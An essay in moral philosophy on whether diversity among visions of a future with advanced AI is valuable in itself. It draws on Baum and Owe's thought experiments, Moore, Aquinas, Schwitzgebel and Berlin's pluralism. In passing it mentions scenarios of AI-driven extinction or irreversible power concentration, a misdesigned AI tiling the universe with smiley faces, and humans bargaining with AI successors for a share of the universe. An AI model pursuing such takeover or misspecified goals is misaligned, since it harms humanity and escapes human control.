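# Is diversity among imagined futures of advanced AI valuable in itself?

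## What is being compared, and what "valuable in itself" means

People who write about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about when it will arrive and how capable it will be. They also imagine very different worlds after it arrives, and disagree about which of them are desirable. Most people would agree that a society benefits from considering several of these imagined futures when it makes decisions. A less familiar question is whether the variety would be valuable even if it improved no decisions. Philosophers have asked this about species and human cultures, but hardly ever about imagined futures.

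Four examples illustrate the range. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works ten to a hundred times faster than people. He describes what the next five to ten years could bring if everything goes right, especially in health, mental health, poverty, government and the meaning of work.

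*AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think of AI as a technology like electricity, whose effects come gradually because people and institutions take time to adopt it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they nevertheless expect those effects to be profound and see many chances to steer them during adoption.

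*Decentralized, Locally-Tailored Technology*, Nyalleng Moorosi's essay for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), describes farmers in Lesotho who run whole markets on their phones by speaking everyday Sesotho, so that neighbours who cannot read or type can take part. A bartering tool would match a man who has spare sheep and wants a cow with someone who has a cow.

### Visions and forecasts

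A vision is a picture of a future with advanced AI, together with a judgement on whether to want it. A forecast is only an estimate of how likely something is. The AI Futures Project has published one of each. Its forecast, *AI 2027* (2025), was the team's best guess about the coming years and ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The team calls its vision, *AI 2040*, "a recommendation, not a prediction".

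Many texts are a bit of both. Amodei admits that his details are guesses, but he includes them because he thinks that a concrete vision advances discussion more than an abstract one, and that people need hope as well as fear to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor call their position as much a prescription as a prediction, since they think human choices could still produce radically different futures.

The distinction matters because there is a clearer reason to resolve disagreements about what will happen than disagreements about what people want. If one person expects superintelligence in 2030 and another expects it in 2040, they cannot both be right, and both have reason to hope that evidence settles the question. A spread of forecasts is useful only until someone knows the answer. Two people who agree on every probability can still want different worlds, and it is far from obvious that more evidence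 would, or should, bring them to agree.

Visions of the future depend partly on matters of fact. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a website where people discuss how to do the most good), traces much of the disagreement over which future to aim for to prior questions: which threats from AI a person fears most, whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage, and whether there are moral truths that a capable enough reasoner could discover. A fair amount of this is empirical, so some of the diversity among visions would disappear if people knew more. Anyone who values the diversity in itself has to say whether they would regret that loss, and regretting it seems odd. It is harder to say whether the disagreement that remained would be valuable in itself.

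### Four things that can be diverse

Talk of a "diverse future" with AI can refer to at least four things:

- The visions that people hold now. These turn up in essays by company heads and in long scenarios, and also in places like DAIR's *Possible Futures Volume 6* (2026), a collection of pieces that participants made at a workshop in Portland, Oregon, in a series that invites drawings and poems as well as prose.
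- The futures that are still open. Lock-in, a state in which nobody can change some feature of the future any longer, shrinks this set, whatever people go on imagining.
- The ways of life inside one future. An imagined world may have room for monks, gamblers and sheep farmers, or for only one sort of person.
- The AI systems themselves. A single superintelligent system might end up in charge, or many systems with different goals might share the world.

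One of these can easily exist without another. Suppose everyone wanted a world of ten thousand self-governing communities, no two alike. There would be almost no diversity among visions, but enormous diversity within that one vision. The opposite would be true if people proposed a hundred rival blueprints, each for a perfectly uniform society. Writers could also keep publishing alternatives long after one company or government had gained an irreversible lead. And a single AI system might in principle protect more ways of life than would survive under many competing systems.

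Whether diversity among imagined futures is valuable in itself is a question about the visions people hold now. Arguments about open options, ways of life or AI systems may be relevant, but they need a further step to support a conclusion about those visions. For instance, showing that people should be free to live in different ways would not by itself show that it is good for them to imagine different futures.

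### Final, intrinsic and instrumental value

A thing has instrumental value when it helps to bring about something else. Much of the usual praise for diverse visions of AI's future is about their instrumental value. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out several possible futures to help policymakers plan. In one of them, growth is strong, but many workers lose their jobs and developers neglect safety as they race one another. Avin (2024) argues in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI, but that exploring many futures leaves people less open to surprise and gives them a common language for discussing which ones to seek or avoid. Someone who valued diverse visions only for these benefits would have no reason to miss them if an easier method provided the same benefits.

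The proper opposite of instrumental value is final value, the value a thing has as an end. Intrinsic value is narrower. A thing has it solely because of its own properties, so it would be good for the thing to exist even if it stood in no relation to anything else. Everyday speech doesn't distinguish the two. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2024) draw on a 1983 paper by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard to separate the question of whether people value a thing as an end or as a means from the question of whether its value comes from the thing itself or from its relations.

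Their example, which they take from the philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, is Napoleon's hat. Napoleon wore black two-cornered hats of felt and silk; about 25 survive, and one fetched $1.4 million at auction a few years ago. Without the connection to Napoleon it would be just another hat, so its value cannot be intrinsic. Yet its admirers do not want it as a means of getting hold of something else. They care about the hat. It has final value without having intrinsic value. (A sceptic might say that they are really after a thrill, which the hat gives them, and that it is a means after all. People can raise the same suspicion about diversity, and it is harder to shake off than it looks.)

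Diversity adds a complication because no single thing has it. A frog has a weight but no diversity, ignoring the microbes in its gut, whereas a frog and a human together have some. Baum and Owe, who argue that many kinds of diversity have at least a little intrinsic value, treat such a pair as one "group object". Diversity then belongs to the group as weight belongs to the frog. Diversity consists of relations, but this does not rule out intrinsic value as long as the relations are between members of the group.

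The value of a set of visions may depend partly on how the set relates to things outside it. Suppose a computer program writes a million descriptions of the future, no two alike, and stores them where nobody will ever read them. The collection would be larger and more varied than anything people have produced, but few would think the world much better for it. Nobody worked these visions out, hopes for them or argues over them. If diversity among visions is valuable because the visions belong to somebody, its value depends on that tie, as the hat's value depends on its tie to Napoleon. Such value can be final even though it is not intrinsic to the set of visions.

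A defender of intrinsic value can answer by expanding the group to include the people along with their visions, which puts the ties inside it. That is fair, but the valuable thing is then a population whose members imagine differently, rather than a set of visions. Here, "valuable in itself" means final value, which either could have. Final value comes in degrees, so diversity among visions might be worth something as an end and still count for little next to safety or justice.

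### Variety, balance and disparity

Comparing the diversity of different sets of visions also requires a definition of diversity. Baum and Owe start from one by Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, in which diversity increases when any of three properties increases and the others stay the same. Variety is the number of kinds, balance is how even their shares are, and disparity is how different the kinds are from each other. For example, a rodent and a frog are more disparate than a rodent and a marsupial.

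Of a hundred magazine articles about the future of AI, 97 might describe abundance under benevolent machines, while one describes self-governing communities, one describes slow and ordinary change, and one describes a world that has refused some machines altogether. Variety is then four, but balance is poor. If each future had 25 articles, variety would still be four and balance would be as good as it can be. If the hundred articles were instead split evenly among four accounts of abundance that differ only in which disease doctors cure first, variety and balance would stay the same, but disparity would fall almost to nothing.

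Disparity is the hardest of these to pin down, since it depends on which differences one counts. If one counts how well people fare, a paradise run by machines and a world in which machines kill everyone are about as far apart as two imagined futures can be. But Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage from their original essay quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), complain that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. If one counts assumptions about what AI is, then, the two futures are close together, and slow, ordinary change is far from both. Avin's worry about the same two extremes concerns balance, because they can absorb all the attention when the large space between them deserves more of it.

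### How the positive visions group

The recent essay *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts hopeful visions of the future into five rough clusters. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and "post-AGI" in the essay means a world where advanced AI has already reshaped the economy and society on a large scale.

| Cluster | What the future is like | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
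| Abundance aligns incentives | AI creates so much wealth, and makes bargaining so cheap, that cooperation pays better than conflict | No one gains a decisive lead first; defence is cheaper than attack; people care more about what they have than about rank |
| Liberal pluralism | Groups and individuals pursue their own ideas of a good life, and nobody may impose theirs on others | People can really leave, even when some parties are vastly more capable than others; they agree on the basic rules |
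| Waypoint futures | Humanity puts off permanent choices and keeps its options open while it reflects | Learning more is worth the delay; the institutions that guard the options do not create a lock-in of their own |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity accepts a bounded share of the universe from its AI successors, in return for survival and flourishing | Humans have some leverage, or the AI systems have their own reasons to deal; the deal holds |
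| Preference extrapolation | AI systems work out what people would want on reflection, and bring it about | The systems do not distort what people want; the results agree, or people can bargain over the differences |

The essay presents the five clusters as ingredients that people can combine, not as rivals. For example, liberal pluralism might be the rule inside humanity's share of a cosmic bargain, and a waypoint might come before any of the others. Some clusters are also closer to each other than others are. Liberal pluralism and waypoint futures largely share an opposition to lock-in, while liberal pluralism and the centralised form of preference extrapolation conflict over whether any agent has the authority to determine values for everyone else. The number of clusters is therefore a poor measure of how diverse the set is.

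It is also a partial map. As its author acknowledges, it draws almost entirely on AI safety, analytic philosophy and the overlapping effective altruist and rationalist communities. It leaves out visions in which humanity hands the future over to AI successors. Neither Moorosi's village markets nor AI as normal technology has an obvious place in it. Amodei's cured diseases are part of a baseline assumed in most of the clusters.

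The essay's most useful distinction, which applies across the clusters, is between destination and framework visions. A destination vision describes an end state, while a framework vision, which the essay calls a "generator", describes rules or processes under which people choose their own ends. Cosmic bargains are a destination because they fix the structure of the future once. Liberal pluralism, waypoint futures and abundance are frameworks because none of them specifies what people will end up doing. Preference extrapolation is harder to classify. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed its centralised form, meant it as a starting process that would help humanity move on to whatever it wanted next, but it works by searching for an answer on which humanity's wishes agree and then acting on it.

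A destination vision succeeds only if the world reaches its end state, and its supporters may close off other options to get there. A framework vision is supposed to keep those options open, and it succeeds if people can keep correcting their course, even when the result would look strange to us.

Someone who favours a framework with room for many ways of life may not think diversity is valuable in itself. The essay describes liberal pluralists as committed to opposing domination, "not to diversity for its own sake". A liberal pluralist would not object if everybody freely converged on one set of values. If everybody converged on liberal pluralism itself, people might live many different lives while sharing almost the same vision of the future.

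The main positions differ on whether that would be a loss. The boldest is that diversity among visions is valuable in itself, so something good would disappear even if nobody were worse off. Another is that diversity has worth because of plural values or liberty. People care about different goods and are entitled to form their own hopes, so the different visions that result deserve respect. A more deflationary view is that many visions are good only for what they help people discover, avoid or decide. Finally, some think diversity should give way to a shared vision, because a society cannot work towards a future its members have never agreed on.

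## The case that diversity has value of its own

The idea that variety is good apart from its uses is much older than any writing about AI. Thomas Aquinas defended it in the thirteenth century. He granted that an angel is better than a stone, but he disagreed with those who inferred that two angels must be better than an angel and a stone. In the translation that appears in First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference*, "two natures are better than one only", so a universe of angels and other things is better than a universe of angels alone. He argued that the perfection of the universe depends on the diversity of natures in it, since different natures fill different grades of goodness, and not on the number of individuals of the same nature.

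A reader who believes in neither angels nor grades of goodness can still use the comparison. One pair is two angels, and the other is an angel and a stone. If the two angels are nevertheless the worse pair, something besides the worth of each member must count. Baum and Owe begin from this thought and ask whether it holds for every sort of diversity, including sorts that nobody has any use for.

### Falling value and organic wholes

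A modern idea related to Aquinas's comes from the debate over how many people there should be. Many people think that a population increase has more value when the population is small than when it is large, even leaving aside its effects on existing people. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, set out principles that capture this view. The view can be generalized to say that each further member of a kind adds less value than the one before.

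A simple formula, which is not Hurka's own, shows what follows for angels and stones. Let the first member of a kind be worth *w*, and let each further member add a fraction *r* of what the previous one added, where *r* is between 0 and 1. Then *n* members are worth

*w*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹),

which stays below *w*/(1 − *r*) however large *n* becomes. If an angel is worth *a* and a stone *s*, two angels are worth *a* + *ra*, and an angel and a stone are worth *a* + *s*. The mixed pair is better only if *s* is greater than *ra*. Suppose a stone is worth a tenth of an angel. Then Aquinas is right only if the second angel adds less than a tenth of what the first one did. Falling value favours variety when it falls steeply, or when the kinds are close to each other in worth. Someone who thinks that one vision of the future is far better than the rest could accept the principle and still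 prefer more copies of the best one.

Philosophers have disputed the principle in its original setting. Hurka wanted a compromise between total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which looks at the average. Hudson, in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, argued that the compromise was no improvement on either. Sider (1991), in *Might theory X be a theory of diminishing marginal value?*, replied that some theories of this type escape Hudson's objections. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, applied plausible assumptions about the size and welfare of the world's population over time to two leading theories of this type and found both nearly equivalent to total utilitarianism. That result depends on facts about human populations, so it does not carry over directly to a handful of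 visions, but it shows that a rule of diminishing value that seems sensible for small numbers can have very little effect at large ones.

Saying that the second angel is worth less than the first also seems odd, since the two may be exactly alike. The philosopher G. E. Moore offered a way to avoid saying this. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that the value of a whole bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole "organic" when its value differs from that sum. For example, he thought that a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is conscious of it, and that consciousness by itself may also have very little, but that consciousness of a beautiful object has a great deal. Each part keeps exactly the value it had, and the extra value belongs to the whole. On this account the second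 angel is as good as the first, but the mixed pair has a value as a whole that two angels lack.

Moore also distinguished parts from means. A good result requires a particular means only because of the laws of nature, whereas a whole could never exist without its parts. Someone who values a varied set of visions as a whole therefore need not treat each vision as a mere means to the set. Moore even thought that a valuable whole might consist entirely of things that are neither good nor bad in themselves. But the principle only allows diversity to have value. It does not imply that variety improves a whole, and Moore pointed out that leaving out a good thing can sometimes make the whole better.

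In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, Moore proposed testing whether a thing has value in itself by imagining it in complete isolation and judging whether its existence would still be good. The test exposes things that people value only because they cannot do without them, among which Moore included freedom. He thought personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty passed most clearly. He also complained that philosophers' ideal worlds leave out great goods and gain nothing by it, and he thought a world with all the great goods would have to be vastly complex. This is a reason to want a lot of diversity within a vision, but whether people should hold different visions is a separate question.

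### The space capsule

Baum and Owe turn Moore's test into a story in which the universe is about to crumble into dust and then nothing. Humanity has time only to launch a capsule that will survive for ever with whatever is inside, though nobody will be left to open it.

Baum and Owe first consider a capsule that can carry three household objects, either a cup, a ball and a shoe or three of the same thing. They would send one of each, though they admit that it is hard to see any intrinsic value in such a collection under ordinary circumstances. They also find that each additional cup adds less than the one before.

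But these objects would be the last relics of human civilisation. Their value might come from that connection, as the value of Napoleon's hat comes from Napoleon, and a mixed set is arguably a better memorial. So Baum and Owe replace them with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, which have never existed before and can exist only inside the capsule. Humanity knows only that they differ from one another. Baum and Owe again choose one of each. People still have a connection to these objects because they select them, so in the last version a random process fills the capsule and people can only hope for a particular result. Baum and Owe still hope for one of each. They confidently conclude that diversity is intrinsically valuable in at least some cases, and they expect most people to have similar intuitions.

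Unlike the cups, the unknown objects could prompt a preference about risk. Someone who has no idea whether a blargh is wonderful or horrible may want one of each because a mixture makes a thoroughly bad result less likely, just as investors spread their money. Random selection does not remove this preference, since people can be cautious in what they hope for. A cleaner version of the example would stipulate that each object has no value by itself. Anyone who still wanted one of each would have the preference the argument depends on, though it might be weaker.

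Baum and Owe then imagine living things in the capsule. If three people were to spend their lives there, and each would live equally well whoever the others were, Baum and Owe would favour a more diverse group, even if the only candidates were violent bank robbers. They would also favour people with different moral views, although they suspect that moral diversity would matter little in a capsule.

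They are less confident when the contents are bad. Suppose the capsule must carry three people in excruciating pain. Would it be better for them to suffer three types of pain or only one? The authors struggle with this but lean towards one, because the existence of a type of pain may be bad in itself. If they are right, whether diversity is good depends on what is diverse. This matters for visions too, since some of them depict worlds that nobody should want.

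### More diversity, and by which measure

Diversity might be good in small amounts but bad in large ones. To examine this, Baum and Owe imagine a box that makes whatever is put in it as diverse as possible, be it a rainforest, the human population or a galaxy. The box changes nothing else and takes no effort to use. The added diversity has no useful or harmful effects.

One intuition is that more diversity is better, since people generally want more of a good thing when they give up nothing to get it. The opposing intuition is that diversity is good only up to a point, after which things become disjointed. The philosopher Katie McShane has imagined a natural world with so many kinds, so unlike each other, that it has hardly any unity. Baum and Owe favour the first view but do not dismiss the second. In real life, too much diversity stops ecosystems and societies from working, and they think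 people carry this expectation over to an imagined box where such harm is ruled out. They also suspect that the wish for a limit is mainly aesthetic, and that people are bad at picturing very complex systems.

If an aesthetic origin weakens the case for a happy medium, it should also weaken the case for diversity. The paper's clearest statement of the intuition in favour of diversity comes from the legal scholar Sienho Yee, who calls diversity beautiful and glorious. The paper does accept that, if the moral intuition resembles a sense of beauty, the comparison with art may reveal something important.

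The choice of measure also matters more when amounts are large. Baum and Owe imagine that the box gives everyone one common language plus a second. If each person's second language were unique, there would be as many languages as possible, but the pattern would be monotonous because every second language would have exactly one speaker. They tentatively prefer some unevenness. Offered a hundred objects, they would choose 80 to 90 types rather than a hundred, with some types occurring more often than others. For similar reasons, they would want some members of a large system to have more connections than others.

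Stirling's measure, by contrast, rewards evenness, so when applied to visions it gives the highest score to a hundred people who each have a utopia that nobody else shares. Baum and Owe's preference would be for a few large movements alongside many smaller ones and some solitary dreamers. The box is also difficult to apply to visions, because it is supposed to change only diversity, and changing what someone hopes for also changes the person.

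### The cosmic genie

The first two stories hold everything else equal, so they cannot show how much diversity is worth. To explore that, Baum and Owe imagine a genie who will rearrange the entire universe in whatever way is morally best, within the laws of physics. Someone might ask for as much wellbeing as possible. If some pattern of atoms produces the most wellbeing in a small space, the genie would repeat it across the cosmos, and the result could have the highest possible wellbeing but very little diversity.

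This picture comes from debates about advanced AI, where one worry is that a badly designed system might cover the universe with smiley faces instead of real happiness. The authors assume their genie makes no such mistakes. Their think tank, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, suggests that developments in AI may make these exotic questions practical.

The two authors disagree here. The first would maximise the other intrinsic values and use diversity only to break ties. The second would give diversity a small weight of its own, and so would sacrifice a little wellbeing for more diversity. If one universe had 1,000 units of wellbeing and consisted of identical tiles, while another had 999 units and was enormously varied, the first author would have to choose the tiles. The second could choose the varied universe if its extra diversity, multiplied by the small weight, came to more than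 one unit of wellbeing.

Exact ties are rare, so a value that only breaks ties would hardly ever affect a real decision, except where people cannot compare the other values precisely enough to tell which option is better. Even the more generous author would accept only a small sacrifice for diversity, and both say that diversity should not weigh heavily when other intrinsic values are at stake.

The genie's choice also concerns the variety inside a single future. None of the three stories is directly about differences in what people imagine.

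### A capsule of visions

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, comes closer to that subject. He asks what we should hope for on a planet at the far side of the galaxy that nobody here will ever see or affect. He expects readers to prefer life to bare rock, and reefs and forests to microbes alone, and to want some of the inhabitants to be able to make art and jokes. He also expects readers to hope that these beings do not all have the same intellectual, aesthetic and ethical opinions. He acknowledges that he has only stated the view vividly, hoping readers already accept it, and has not argued for it.

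We cannot reach his planet, but differences of opinion could still be useful to the people who live there. He says such benefits are not why he hopes for diversity, but it is hard to be sure they have no influence when one is picturing a lively society that argues and collaborates. The capsule is a stricter test, but nobody in these sources has applied it to imagined futures, so the version below is an adaptation and its judgements are not Baum and Owe's.

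The universe is ending as before, and the capsule has room for three documents, each describing a future with advanced AI and explaining why it would be good. One option is to send three copies of the same vision, say of cured diseases and general abundance. The other is to send that vision once, along with one of self-governing communities and one of a people who have given up some machines. The three visions are equally well written and describe equally good worlds. No one will ever read the documents, so they can't influence any decisions, and none of the futures can come about.

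Anyone who preferred the cup, the ball and the shoe will probably prefer the three different documents. But the documents are relics too. Somebody once hoped for each of these worlds, and three copies of one document would leave out what the other people hoped for. To set those hopes aside, suppose that a random process produced the texts letter by letter and that nobody ever hoped for any of these worlds. Three different texts may still seem slightly better than three copies, but hardly more so than three different blarghs did. Any remaining value would belong equally to three different shopping lists. It is doubtful whether the capsule still contains visions at all, since nobody wants the futures the texts describe.

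Visions need people to have them, so suppose the capsule holds three people who live in separate rooms, never meet, and have equally good lives. Each spends the evenings imagining a future that cannot happen. They might imagine three different futures or all imagine the same one. Because they never meet, different visions cannot be useful by making their conversation better. The preference for different visions may well be stronger here than the preference for different random texts.

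That preference could be about the visions or about the people, and an example can separate the two. Suppose that a monk, a gambler and a sheep farmer all hope for the same future, while triplets with the same upbringing and habits hope for three different ones. Someone who cares about diverse visions as such should prefer the triplets, and someone who mainly cares about diverse people should prefer the other group. Neither choice is obvious. What people hope for is part of what they are like, so the triplets are less alike than their shared upbringing and habits suggest.

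A second comparison concerns how people came to agree. In one capsule, all three people hope for the same future because the launch crew taught it to them. In the other, each person worked out that same future alone. Neither capsule has any diversity of visions, so if the second seems better, much of what is depressing about uniform visions is that people have borrowed them. Schwitzgebel quotes a related thought from the philosopher Alexander Nehamas, who finds a world where everyone loves the same things desolate, even if they all love Shakespeare or Bach. As Schwitzgebel explains it, taste requires originality and is bound up with what is distinctive about a person's life.

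Moore would also have placed most of the value with the people. In *The Ideal* he allowed that a beautiful thing may have some value when nobody is aware of it, but thought this negligible next to the value of being conscious of beauty. The capsule best supports a similar conclusion about visions, that there is something good about a population whose members imagine different futures for themselves. This gives little reason to multiply visions that nobody holds.

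### Valuing disagreement about value

People who want different futures often disagree about what is good. Baum and Owe note that if moral diversity is intrinsically valuable, then it is good in itself that people disagree about what is good in itself, including whether diversity is. They do not find that implausible. But a person who is confident in her own moral views thinks that people with other views are mistaken and pursue worse ends, so it is not clear why she should be glad that they disagree with her. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues concluded in a 2003 study, which Baum and Owe cite, that moral diversity is unlike other kinds of diversity.

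*Seven Theses Against Viewpoint Diversity*, from the American Association of University Professors, argues more bluntly that people who value a variety of views intrinsically end up not caring whether a particular view is true or good. This would be a fair criticism of someone who valued nothing else. But a person can value more than one thing, and Baum and Owe give diversity so little weight that truth could easily come first. A person can also believe something and be pleased that others don't, without contradiction. Schwitzgebel, for example, ends his essay by welcoming readers who disagree with him.

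The position is still awkward in practice. Someone who held it would have a slight reason to stop persuading people once nearly everyone agreed with her, even if she were certain she was right.

Schwitzgebel gives two reasons for not treating ethics as an exception. The first is that ethics is full of dilemmas and often has no single best answer. The second is that ethical values are inseparable from the rest of life, so a farmer and a professional athlete will naturally care about different things. The first reason shows only that some diversity is permissible, not that it is good. A commenter on the essay objected that moral correctness should take priority over diversity where one choice might really be wrong.

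Some visions of the future differ without anybody being wrong, as when one person dreams of a world of craft workshops and another of a life spent among the stars. But if one vision gives everybody a say and another keeps half the population in servitude, somebody is wrong. Diversity is most plausibly valuable in itself when the differences are of the first kind. Limiting the claim to those differences also helps its defenders avoid a problem discussed in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values* (Hicks 2026), that they seem obliged to cultivate racist views for the sake of variety.

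### Objections from context, sickness and taste

Baum and Owe answer several critics who deny that diversity has intrinsic value even in simpler cases. Patrick Shin, in a 2009 article on racial diversity, imagines violent bank robbers who have taken hostages. He thinks it would be absurd to care how racially diverse the robbers or the hostages are, and he says the same about donors to disaster relief. In his view, racial diversity matters only in certain settings, such as education, and a value that depends on the setting is not intrinsic.

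Baum and Owe accept the last step but do not agree that diversity is worthless among robbers or donors. Their capsule example is a better answer than their appeal to Yee's feeling that diversity is glorious, which Shin evidently does not share. In a real robbery, the danger is so great that nobody would notice any small value diversity had. The capsule example removes the danger, and Baum and Owe find that they still favour the diverse group.

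The objection also leaves open that diversity is valuable for its own sake, because something can have that kind of value even when the value depends on its setting, as Napoleon's hat does because he wore it. Still, this dependence is a reason to suspect that diversity is only useful. Few people would care whether the passengers on a stranded train had different visions of AI, but many would care whether the members of a parliament did. Visions in a parliament affect what happens, so people seem to care about diversity there because it is useful. A defender would have to say that diversity also has value of its own on the train, but too little to notice.

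Mathieu Bouville observes that women are underrepresented in prison, so one could make prisons more diverse by locking up more women. Baum and Owe reply that this shows at most that other things can outweigh diversity, which they already accept. Bouville and Sahotra Sarkar give examples that are harder to answer. More sickness would increase diversity in a population where most people are healthy, as would more poverty in a wealthy population.

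Baum and Owe first respond by removing the harm. They compare a policy that leaves two wealthy families with one that leaves a wealthy family and a poor family, and stipulate that all four families are equally happy. The mixed result then no longer seems clearly worse. It might even be better, because people would find happiness in different ways, though Baum and Owe count that as an instrumental benefit of the difference in wealth. They add that wealth and poverty differ in amount, whereas people who value biological or social diversity usually mean differences in type. They also point out that equal wealth would count as more diverse under Stirling's definition.

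This last point fits badly with their discussion of the box, where they wanted a measure that gives some credit for uneven amounts. On such a measure, a mixture of rich and poor could again count as more diverse. They would be safer relying on the harm. Sickness and poverty are bad for the people who suffer them, and any small value that diversity has does not come close to making up for that.

George Sher dismisses the intrinsic value of social diversity as personal opinion based on aesthetic taste. Baum and Owe answer that the same charge would apply to every claim about intrinsic value and do away with a large part of moral philosophy. Their answer works against a critic who distrusts all intuitions about intrinsic value. A more selective critic could say that almost everyone agrees that agony is bad, while even two co-authors who both favour diversity disagree about what it is worth.

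Part of the trouble is that "intrinsic value" can sound like a metaphysical claim. In *Toward a consensus on the intrinsic value of biodiversity*, Morrow (2024) separates a weak sense of the term from stronger ones, which imply that a thing has moral standing or that its value is strongly objective. Morrow argues that biodiversity probably doesn't have intrinsic value in these stronger senses, but can plausibly have it in the weak sense, which is neutral on both questions. The same could be true of a diversity of visions, and accepting this wouldn't require believing that a set of visions has rights or that its value would exist without anyone to value it.

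### Whether the intuition is a habit

A mixed set of tools, crops or opinions is often more useful than a uniform one, and people may have learned to like variety for that reason. They might still like it inside a capsule where it has no use. A reader makes this case in a comment under the philosopher Walter Veit's post replying to Schwitzgebel, arguing that a thought experiment that reveals a shared preference shows at most something about human psychology, and that people respond to variation because it has tended to go with resilience and adaptability.

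The suspicion is especially hard for Baum and Owe to dismiss because they use the same reasoning. They discount people's preference for a moderate amount of diversity, arguing that people learned it from real systems, in which too much diversity does harm. But people also live in a world where a cup, a ball and a shoe are more useful than three cups. They may still favor variety out of habit, even when they are told that the objects will never have a use or when the objects have meaningless names.

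A defender can reply that the origin of an attitude does not settle whether it is correct. People presumably came to hate pain because avoiding it kept them alive, and pain is still bad. That is true, but anyone in pain can tell that it is bad, and nobody experiences the value of a varied capsule in a comparable way. One test is to consider kinds of variety that are a nuisance in daily life, such as incompatible electrical plugs. If a capsule with three plugs that fit different sockets still seemed better than one with three that fit the same socket, habit would be a weaker explanation for the preference.

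All of this evidence comes from very few people. Baum and Owe report their own intuitions, which sometimes diverge, and they call several of their findings tentative. They expect others to agree but did not survey anyone to check. Schwitzgebel adds one more opinion, and says he has no argument against a reader who would prefer the lifeless rock. Support is broader for the diversity of species. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, notes that many people see reasons to prevent extinctions beyond new medicines and the pleasures of birdwatching, and the preamble to the UN's biodiversity treaty refers to intrinsic value. But species are living things that people can destroy, and they are very different from the various ideas of what the world should be like after advanced AI.

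## The case from plural values and liberty

Someone with no opinion on whether variety is good in itself may still believe that good things conflict with one another and that people should be free to choose between them. Both beliefs are more common than the belief that variety is good in itself. If they implied that it is good for people to have many visions of the future, the case for diversity would have a firmer basis than a few philosophers' intuitions.

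### Why no future can have everything

The best-known account of how good things conflict comes from Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford. He explained how he arrived at it in "The Pursuit of the Ideal", an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988. As a student he noticed that thinkers who agreed on little else all assumed that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that the true answers all fit together. If they were right, someone who knew enough could describe the perfect society.

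Machiavelli made Berlin doubt this. A republic like ancient Rome needs bold and proud citizens, while Christian morality asks for humility and the acceptance of suffering. Machiavelli pointed out that people who live by the Christian virtues cannot build such a republic, but he did not condemn those virtues, and he left his readers to choose. Berlin went on to find other conflicts. The Homeric Greeks were cruel and oppressed the weak, but they produced the *Iliad*, and a more enlightened age cannot produce another. Rigorous justice leaves no room for mercy, and complete freedom for the powerful destroys the weak.

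He concluded in *A Philosophical Self-Portrait* (1996) that if ultimate values are incompatible, a perfect world that combines them all is incoherent as well as unattainable.

Berlin called his position pluralism and distinguished it from relativism, which treats a difference in values like one person's preference for coffee and another's for champagne, with nothing more to discuss. He thought basic values are objective, and that people can understand values they do not share. We can see how a person might live well by the standards of ancient Greece without wanting to live that way ourselves. He also refused any compromise over slavery and torture, so his pluralism does not support a vision in which half of humanity serves the other half.

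Advanced AI might remove some of these conflicts by reducing the scarcity that causes them. Berlin observed that a society may have to curtail liberty to feed the hungry, and machines that made food almost free would ease that problem. Other conflicts would survive any amount of wealth, and those are enough for Berlin's argument. Showing mercy means giving up part of what strict justice demands, and nobody can plan carefully and act spontaneously at the same time. As *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out, goods that depend on rank also stay scarce, because abundance does not let everyone come first.

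### From many goods to many visions

Someone who wanted to defend a diversity of visions on this basis could argue as follows:

1. There are several basic goods, and they do not reduce to one.
2. Some of these goods conflict, so no society can fully realise all of them.
3. So no single future can realise everything worth wanting.
4. A vision depicts one future, so no single vision can show everything worth wanting.
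5. It is good if people's visions, taken together, show more of what is worth wanting.
6. So it is good that people have many different visions.

Berlin argued that goods are plural and that they conflict. This suggests that no single society can realise every good, but the same conclusion is less secure for a whole future, because a future can contain many societies. A framework vision might have room for proud republics on one continent and monasteries on another. It would still leave out some goods, because a monastery that its members may leave at any moment cannot offer an irrevocable vow, and a republic that may not make war on its neighbours lacks some of what Machiavelli admired.

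The larger gap is in the argument's last step, because the conflict of goods does not show that people's visions ought to cover more of them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) says that teaching may be a better career for him than surgery, but that there need not be one career that is best for him, only several that are no worse than each other. If all his school friends had happily become teachers, none of them would have chosen wrongly. The town would be short of surgeons, but that makes variety useful, not good in itself. A plurality of goods makes it reasonable for people to want different futures without making it regrettable if they want the same one.

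The philosopher Bernard Williams tried to close a similar gap in 1978, when he introduced a volume of Berlin's essays. He reasoned that if there are many genuine values, a society devoted to only one neglects or suppresses the others, so "more, to this extent, must mean better". This is a good reason to want many goods to exist, but a vision does not bring about the goods it depicts.

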